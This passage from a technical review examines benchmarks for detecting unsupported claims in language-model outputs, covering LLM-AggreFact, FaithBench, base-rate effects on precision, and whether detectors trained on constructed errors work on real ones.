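Belikova and Rykov conclude that two scores are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are sufficiently alike in their examples, labels, units, conversion steps and metric. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck shows how much these matter:

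| Test | Metric | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-AggreFact | balanced accuracy | 77.4% |
| Sample from 14 datasets, original labels | macro-F1 | 73.4% |
| The same sample, cleaned | macro-F1 | 81.2% |
| FaithBench, whole summaries | balanced accuracy | 55.7% |
| FaithBench, summaries split into claims | balanced accuracy | 60.1% |

Seo and colleagues measured the two macro-F1 scores. The FaithBench scores are from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Si and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 86.4% for FaithLens on a small cleaned sample. For the same reason, this doesn't put FaithLens ahead of the model at the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, which has a balanced accuracy of 79.5%.

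### LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact converts eleven human-labelled datasets to one format consisting of a document, a claim and a yes-or-no label. Partly supported claims count as unsupported. The last column shows the balanced accuracy of nimble-v4-max, the best published system in mid-November 2026.

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Test claims | Unsupported | nimble-v4-max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
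| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries by fine-tuned models such as T5, BART and PEGASUS | 558 | 10% | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries by the same kinds of models | 558 | 49% | 78.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interview summaries by six models, including GPT-3.5 and Vicuna | 726 | 24% | 73.3 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Council meeting summaries by the same six models | 772 | 19% | 82.4 |
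| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences written by people | 358 | 69% | 87.1 |
| REVEAL | Steps in language models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 89.0 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from four AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 75.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from language models' answers | 1,566 | 76% | 80.2 |
| ExpertQA | Answers by six systems to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 60.4 |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% | 89.0 |
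| *RAGTruth* | Responses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B | 16,371 | 8% | 90.5 |

All eleven datasets came out in 2023 or 2024. The text in AggreFact was generated by models that predate ChatGPT, and the text in RAGTruth by models from 2023. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch errors in the output of late-2026 models.

The headline score is the unweighted average of the eleven balanced accuracies, so small datasets count as much as large ones. *RAGTruth* supplies 56% of the claims but only one eleventh of the score. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported summaries, and missing one more of them lowers the average by 0.08 points. That is more than the 0.06-point lead that Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, has over nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore's lead comes from AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 76.5%. Without that dataset, GauntletScore would average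 79.8% and nimble-v4-max 80.6%.

Pooling all the claims would be worse, though, because a detector can get a high pooled score just by recognising which dataset each claim comes from. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text, on 45 development claims from each of the 11 datasets. (Models of this kind hold the top five places on the leaderboard.) Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% when averaged over the datasets and 79.3% when pooled. A rule that accepts every claim from the six datasets in which most claims are supported, and rejects every claim from the other five, would score only 50% on each dataset. Its pooled score on this sample would be 78.6%, almost the same as Jev's.

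Wrong labels probably limit some of the scores. On ExpertQA, the six best published systems score between 59.0% and 60.6%. When Seo and colleagues cleaned their sample, the number of ExpertQA claims labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29. On the cleaned claims, Si and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 82.6% for GPT-5.2. The metrics differ and the cleaned sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that errors in the original labels account for much of ExpertQA's difficulty.

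### FaithBench

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects cases that are hard for detectors. The cases come from passages that ten language models summarised for a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini, Command-R and Mistral-7B. Most date from 2024, so they are newer than the models in LLM-AggreFact but about two years old now.

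The researchers ran five detectors on the summaries and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten. After dropping noisy passages, they had 660 summaries of 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspicious phrases and graded them. For a summary of the Elm Street item, the grades might work like this:

| Grade | Meaning | Possible statement |
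| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | The source supports it. | The work will cost $4 million. |
| Benign | It goes beyond the source, but knowledge or common sense supports it. | Drivers will need another route. |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination. | The nine-member council voted to close the bridge. |
| Unwanted | It contradicts the source, or adds something neither supported nor true. | The work will take three months. |

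Each summary receives the worst grade of any phrase in it. To test detectors, Bao and colleagues counted questionable and unwanted summaries as hallucinated, and benign ones as acceptable. A detector trained to treat any addition as unsupported will therefore lose points for flagging benign additions.

FaithBench tested twelve detectors, whose balanced accuracies ranged from 44.9% to 57.7%, with GPT-4-Turbo the highest. These scores do not mean that detectors are useless on ordinary summaries, because FaithBench selected examples on which detectors disagreed. If two detectors disagree on every example, exactly one of them is right each time, so their balanced accuracies must average 50%. FaithBench used five detectors and allowed some agreement, so their average need not be exactly 50%, but the selection still pushes their scores towards it. The *MiniCheck* models were not used in the selection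 and scored only 50.5% to 55.0%, so the examples do seem to be hard for other detectors too.

Tamber and colleagues later used a version with 75 passages, dropping the benign and questionable summaries and using the annotators' majority grade. With essentially the same prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% to 62.5%. o3-mini had the best score without worked examples, 68.8%, and reached 84.0% when the prompt also included the other nine summaries of the same passage with the annotators' marks. This method is useful for comparing new language models on those 75 passages, but a deployed detector won't have nine annotated summaries of each document it checks.

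### Choices that move a score

A detector that ranks claims well but gives most of them probabilities below 0.5 will have poor balanced accuracy at that threshold and much better balanced accuracy at a lower one. *MiniCheck* reports that a version of SummaC averages 62.1% on LLM-AggreFact with a fixed threshold and 71.3% with a threshold chosen for each dataset on its validation data. The *MiniCheck* model gains only 0.4 points from the same tuning. The tuned score is a fair estimate only for developers who have labelled examples from the documents the detector will check. The maintainers of LLM-AggreFact rank systems without this tuning, although they recommend trying it in practice.

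Choosing a threshold on the test examples inflates the score. Do Rosario and Atef built a system that accepts Jev's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses GPT-6 Astra's answer. The system scored 75.8% with the threshold chosen on the same claims used for scoring, and 74.1% with the threshold chosen on other claims. This 1.7-point difference is larger than the one-point spread between the leaderboard's top five.

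**Sentences and whole answers.** Averaging a detector's sentence scores can hide a single false sentence in a long answer. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but small error rates per sentence add up, as they do for human annotators, so the detector will reject many long answers that are faithful.

Tamber and colleagues compared judging whole summaries with splitting them into claims first. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent:

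| Detector | FaithBench, whole | FaithBench, split | *RAGTruth* summaries, whole | *RAGTruth* summaries, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 55.7 | 60.1 | 79.4 | 73.3 |
| TrueTeacher | 53.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 56.5 |

Splitting helps all three on FaithBench and hurts two of them on RAGTruth, so neither method is better in general. Splitting matters much less when the claims are already short. Si and colleagues tested mostly single-sentence claims and found that splitting changed no system's average by more than 0.5 points.

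**Overlap with the training data.** HHEM-2.1-Open, Vectara's detector, was partly trained on *RAGTruth*, so its scores in the last two columns may be inflated. AggreFact combines nine older datasets, including FRANK and the XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, and a developer who trains on any of these must check for shared articles. Overlap doesn't always raise scores. Some of the claims behind *MiniCheck*'s synthetic documents came from WiCE, presumably from a part not used for testing, yet the model's WiCE score rose from 72.2% to 75.5% when the researchers left that synthetic data out. LLM-AggreFact's labels have been public for years, and nobody outside the developer can check whether a large commercial model was trained on them.

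**Labels from related models.** If the labels come from a language model, a related detector can score well by repeating its mistakes, as happened on TRIVIA+. Using language models to help correct labels can cause a milder form of this problem. Seo and colleagues had people review only the labels that differed from the answer of at least one of four models, so any correction moved a label towards a model's answer. They left those four models out of their ranking. Among the other nine systems, MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth after the corrections, and o1 rose from third to second. Some of that change probably reflects better labels, since people confirmed the corrections. But o1 comes from the same company as two of the four models and may tend to give similar answers, so leaving out the four doesn't fully remove the bias.

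### Precision and the base rate

Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can make different mistakes. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%. Their scores were still close because Jev also accepted more of the supported claims. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra.

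Balanced accuracy also doesn't depend on how common errors are, whereas a user who has to look at every flagged output cares a great deal about this. Let r be the base rate, the share of outputs that are unsupported. TPR is the share of unsupported outputs that the detector flags (its recall), and FPR is the share of supported outputs that it flags by mistake. Among N outputs, rN are unsupported and the detector correctly flags rN·TPR of them. It also wrongly flags (1 − r)N·FPR of the supported ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

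precision = r·TPR / [ r·TPR + (1 − r)·FPR ]

Take an invented detector with 90% recall and 10% false alarms, and give it 1,000 outputs:

| | r = 50% | r = 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported outputs | 500 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Precision | 90% | 16% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% |

At the lower base rate, about five of every six flags are wrong. To get back to 90% precision with the same recall, the detector would have to raise no more than two false alarms among the 980 supported outputs, a false alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 10%.

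The same thing happens with real test data. These figures are for GauntletScore, with precision calculated from the rates that Hobbs and Hinson report:

| Dataset | Base rate | Recall | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVEAL | 77% | 85.3% | 4.0% | 90.6% | 99% |
| *RAGTruth* | 8% | 90.8% | 15.1% | 87.8% | 34% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 10% | 57.9% | 5.0% | 76.5% | 57% |

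The system's balanced accuracy is 11 points higher on RAGTruth than on AggreFact-CNN, but its flags are much less likely to be correct on RAGTruth.

The base rate depends on the unit as well. About 35% of *RAGTruth*'s test responses contain a marked error, but only 8% of the separate claims in LLM-AggreFact's version of *RAGTruth* are unsupported. A developer therefore has to measure r on outputs from the model that the detector will check, using the same unit that the detector will flag.

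Counting the detector's own flags is not enough. It flags a share f = r·TPR + (1 − r)·FPR of all outputs, so the invented detector would flag 11.6% of them at a base rate of 2%. If TPR and FPR are known for similar outputs, the base rate can be recovered as

r = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Hallucination rates are often published without this correction. Vectara's leaderboard uses HHEM to count hallucinations, and Hobbs and Hinson cite rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on 22 October 2026 for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. HHEM must have raised some false alarms and missed some errors, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Having people label a few hundred outputs, drawn at random rather than from the flagged ones, would give a more direct estimate of r.

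## How detectors trained on constructed errors do on real outputs

If constructed errors are easier to detect than natural ones, a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector will work in practice, though training on them could still help it find natural errors. FactCC's edits, for example, were very easy to detect for the detectors trained on them. Those detectors did fairly well on real CNN/DailyMail summaries but scored close to chance on XSum.

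### Whether constructed errors are easier

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ partly because they consider constructed errors misleading as tests. They checked 23 earlier benchmarks for seven properties:

- natural errors, neither inserted nor requested
- test labels verified by people
- long sources, as in systems that retrieve documents
- training labels with realistic noise
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
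- outputs from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 has all seven. TRIVIA+ does, though its makers also wrote the list.

The questions and passages in TRIVIA+ come from five existing datasets, which range from web searches to medical documents. Three models wrote the answers: Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model that the researchers can't name for legal reasons. To raise the share of errors, the researchers filtered for answers that shared few words with the reference, which could have favoured obvious errors. But the detectors' AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between groups of examples with different amounts of word overlap.

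Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on three datasets and tested each version on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge, without training it. The balanced accuracies and error shares below are approximations calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| | HaluEval (constructed) | *RAGTruth* questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
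| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned detector, F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Prompted judge, F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuned detector, balanced accuracy | 99.6% | 81% | 74% |
| Prompted judge, balanced accuracy | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| Share of test answers with an error | 50% | 18% | 35% |

F1 exaggerates the difference between the datasets because precision falls when errors are rarer. The judge's balanced accuracy is as high on *RAGTruth* as on HaluEval, so HaluEval's errors don't seem to be easier for a model that can rely only on the source. The large gap appears only after fine-tuning, which lets a detector learn what ChatGPT's wrong answers look like. The 99.6% is also suspiciously high, because HaluEval probably contains "wrong" answers that the passage supports, and a detector that really compared each answer with its passage should disagree with more than 0.4% of the labels.

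Annotators mislabelled some examples in both natural datasets, which also limits the scores on them. Each version of the detector was trained and tested on a single dataset, so the results show only how easily it can separate the two classes there. They don't show how well a detector trained on one dataset would do on another, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

The judge did slightly better than the fine-tuned detector on TRIVIA+, and most of its advantage came from long sources:

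| Length of source | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | Prompted judge, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 characters | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 characters | 0.702 | 0.722 |
| Over 5,000 characters | 0.504 | 0.621 |

Chen and colleagues don't report the share of errors among the long examples, so a lower share could explain some of the fall. The fall is still a warning for anyone who trains on constructed data, because the sources in such data are often short. HaluEval's question-answering passages average 344 characters, and the longest has 1,557.

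*Grounding Probes* (2026) includes a test in the opposite direction, with detectors trained on natural errors and tested on constructed ones. The detectors are small classifiers that take as input the activations of an "observer", a language model that processes the text but didn't write it. After training only on *RAGTruth*, the detectors had an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, depending on the observer. For three of the four observers, this was higher than on *RAGTruth*. On HaluEval's summaries the AUROC was 0.643 to 0.704, which is 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on *RAGTruth*'s summaries.

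Constructed errors are not always easier to detect than natural ones. HaluEval's wrong answers were easy to detect even for detectors not trained on any of them, but its faulty summaries were harder to detect than natural ones. Length may partly explain the result for questions, because HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, and a detector trained on *RAGTruth* may have learned that longer responses contain more errors.

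### From inserted errors to real peer reviews

Lin and colleagues tested whether training on constructed errors helps with errors that nobody inserted. Their dataset, HalluPeer, consists of scientific papers and peer reviews of them. A review sentence counts as hallucinated if the paper contradicts it or doesn't support it, while opinions about the paper's quality don't count. They made the errors as follows:

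1. They started with nine broad types of error, such as wrong numbers, wrong names and overgeneralisation. Three language models divided these into subtypes, and experts merged the ones that overlapped.
2. They collected human-written reviews for two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They kept only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, the overall assessment of a paper's reviews, because these seemed less likely to contain mistakes already.
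3. A language model chose error types that suited each sentence. A wrong number, for example, needs a sentence with a number in it.
4. Qwen3-32B rewrote the sentence to include the error.
5. A language model compared the two versions and discarded any rewrite that still meant the same.

The last step doesn't check the new sentence against the paper. If the rewrite replaces the dataset a reviewer named with another that the paper also uses, the label is wrong.

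Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these examples. On constructed errors in NeurIPS reviews, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.90 for whole reviews and 0.91 for sentences, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 for a prompted GPT-5.2. Half of the reviews contain an error, so flagging all of them would score 0.67, only slightly below GPT-5.2's score for whole reviews.

Qwen3-32B wrote the errors used to train the detector. To test whether the detector had learned patterns specific to that model, Lin and colleagues had Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B write new test errors. The detector's F1 changed by no more than 0.02. For naming the type of error, most changes were within 0.05 and the largest was 0.066. These results make it unlikely that traces of one particular model matter much. Lin and colleagues conclude more broadly that the detector doesn't depend on superficial traces, but in every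 version a language model wrote the faulty sentences and people wrote the sound ones, so the detector could still have relied on differences between model and human writing.

Unaltered reviews are a better test of this. Two experts read 1,161 NeurIPS reviews alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found a hallucination in 20 of the reviews. In separate checks, the researchers found reviewers who wrote "phi-3" when the model was Phi-2, or asked why a threshold was 0.5 when the paper gave it as 0.2. The fine-tuned detectors in the table were trained only on constructed errors in ICLR reviews.

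| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | False-alarm rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 29.5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 23.1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 34.0% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |

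The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors but flagged 272 reviews, so its precision was about 7%. In another check, the researchers inspected 200 passages that their detector had flagged in a larger set of reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%) as errors. Some of the false alarms arose because reviewers had repeated exaggerated claims from the papers.

The model that found all 20 errors had already found 19 before fine-tuning, so its recall barely improved. With so few errors, its true recall could be as low as 83%. Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on false alarms, which fell by 85 for the larger model and by 124 for the smaller one. Constructed data therefore helped with errors that nobody had inserted. A detector that only recognised machine-written sentences would be unlikely to find all 20, since flagging 272 reviews at random would find about five.

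Human reviewers made these mistakes, however, and language models may make different ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did far better without any training for the task, missing three errors but raising only three false alarms. The remaining argument for the trained detector is its lower cost. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model checking the reviews it flags.

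The scores on constructed reviews were a poor guide to this result. When Lin and colleagues tested the ICLR-trained detector on constructed errors in NeurIPS reviews, its precision was 87%, its recall 85% and its false-alarm rate about 13%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be about 10% if only 1.7% of reviews contained an error, as in the real sample. Most of the drop from 87% to 7% therefore comes from the lower base rate. The rest comes from the higher false-alarm rate on real reviews, perhaps because the constructed set includes only reviews that agreed with the meta-review.

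### Constructed and natural training data compared

HalluPeer can't show whether training on natural errors would have worked better, because 20 errors are too few to train on. A fair comparison would require training the same base model on equal-sized sets of constructed and natural errors, then testing both detectors on natural errors.

Two experiments come close to measuring how much detectors lose by training on constructed errors instead of real ones, and their results differ in size. When Deshpande and colleagues replaced the real errors in *RAGTruth*'s training data with synthetic ones, their detector became clearly worse at judging real responses. Gekhman and colleagues' large detector did only about one point better when trained on real summaries than on constructed ones, when the same strong model had labelled both.

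The conditions in the first experiment favoured natural errors. The original training responses came from the same models and tasks as the test responses, and in the synthetic versions a detector could infer a response's label from its authorship. Constructed errors may well be nearly as good for training as natural ones when the labels are good and authorship is no clue, but no experiment has tested this on recent models' outputs.

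There is no matched comparison on FaithBench either. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, whose developers used synthetic data, and *TrueTeacher*, which was trained mainly on real summaries, scored almost the same on FaithBench summaries split into claims. But the models differ in too many other ways for these scores to show which kind of training data works better.

Results from Liu and colleagues show some transfer from constructed errors, since training on them improved Qwen3-4B almost as much on *RAGTruth* as on HaluEval. The results also show how much it can help to train on data from the test benchmark. HHEM, which has only 110 million parameters but was trained on part of *RAGTruth*, had a macro-F1 of 73.7% there, higher than o4-mini or the model trained by Liu and colleagues. But its macro-F1 was only 46.6% on DROP and 40.9% on FinanceBench, where its accuracy was about 50%.

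Detectors can also transfer poorly between two datasets of constructed errors. When Pandit and colleagues trained detectors on either MedHallu or HaluEval alone, accuracy was 15 to 19 points lower on the other dataset. A drop in accuracy can therefore occur without a change from constructed to natural errors. The two datasets also differ in subject matter, answer length and labelling rules, which may explain the drop.

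In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on a language model's activations in three tasks that involve a source. Some training errors came from the model's own outputs, and others from reference texts that people had edited. The classifiers transferred poorly from edited texts to the model's own errors, but they also transferred poorly from one task to another. Ridder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that natural and synthetic errors differ.

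That is a reasonable conclusion for detectors that use activations, but it may not apply to those that use only text. When a person inserts an error, the model processes words it might never have generated, which could affect its activations. A detector that compares an answer with a source doesn't depend on those activations. Training activation-based detectors on natural data doesn't guarantee that they transfer either, as Dubanowska and colleagues found for methods developed on *RAGTruth*.

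Any future comparison will need several training runs. Changing the random seed alone moved F1 by about two points in the experiments by Mulakkayala and colleagues, so a one-point advantage for either kind of data in a single run could be due to the seed.

### The dispute over constructed data

In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) argue for constructed errors on practical grounds. They work at the travel company Expedia and wanted to check generated summaries and property descriptions. They agree that natural errors are more valuable, but say a well-designed system makes too few of them early in development, so a developer who waits for them may have nothing to test with. They also point out that programmers routinely write artificial test cases.

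HalluPeer's figures support the claim that real errors are scarce. Experts found one faulty review in every 58, so collecting 1,000 would require reading about 58,000 reviews and the papers they discuss.

The experiments by Jing and colleagues give weaker support to their position. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite sentences from real outputs, either changing a fact or adding one, and then fine-tuned an earlier version of HHEM on altered property descriptions. The table shows the average error (lower is better) of HHEM's scores, which run from 1 (unfaithful) to 5 (faithful).

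| Sentences | HHEM before training | HHEM trained on added facts | Prompted GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, assumed faithful | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| With a changed fact | 1.02 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| With an added fact | 2.24 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

Training made HHEM much better at finding altered sentences but worse at accepting sound ones. Over the whole test set, its average error fell from 1.22 to 0.56, below GPT-4's 0.66. But about 62% of the test sentences were altered, even though the argument for constructing errors is that real ones are rare. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the untrained HHEM would have the lower average error whenever fewer than about 21% of sentences were unfaithful. A developer might still prefer the trained version if missed errors would do serious harm. The test errors were also all synthetic, so the experiment can't show whether the training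 helps with natural ones.

The case against constructed errors comes largely from machine translation. A 2023 study by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, as summarised by Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, argued that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from real translation hallucinations, which include translations that get stuck repeating themselves and translations partly or wholly detached from the source. They also found that the translation model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its output, was often as good as more complex methods at identifying these failures.

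Results from Obeysekara and Jayatilleke partly support this argument. On their constructed errors, the trained detector had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for the translation model's confidence. Their search for the best combination of methods gave confidence no weight. A developer who tested only on constructed errors might therefore discard a method that works well on real ones. The comparison favors the detector, though, because it was trained on the same kinds of edit that it was tested on, while the translation model had to score sentences it hadn't generated.

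The detector learned to use the source. It flagged 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with the right Sinhala sentence, and all of them when they were paired with a different one. Removing the source at test time lowered AUROC from 0.970 to 0.507, which is about chance. But a version trained without sources reached 0.850, so the edits do leave clues in the English text that removing the source at test time did not reveal.

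Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems. It flagged 433 (29%) of the worst system's translations and 51 (3.4%) of the best system's. The 3.4% rate is lower than the detector's false-alarm rate on correct translations in the test set, so all 51 flags could be false alarms. Nobody has labelled these translations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that thresholds chosen on balanced synthetic data flag too much real output.

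Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constructed errors may differ from unintentional ones, but they consider flaws in synthetic data less serious when the data is used only for training. Their results support this, since their detector outperformed a prompted GPT-4 judge on real chatbot responses. HalluPeer's results are also consistent with this, because constructed training data helped, while scores on constructed test data greatly overstated detector performance. The objection by Guerreiro and colleagues is therefore stronger against constructed test sets than against constructed training sets.

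Developers who have few natural errors need not rely on a threshold chosen with constructed ones. Measuring recall requires natural errors, but measuring false alarms requires mainly sound outputs, which any working system produces in large numbers. When errors are rare, the share of all outputs that a detector flags is a good estimate of its false-alarm rate, and calculating it requires no labelling. In the authentic peer reviews, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged 23.4% of all reviews, close to its true false-alarm rate of 22.1%.
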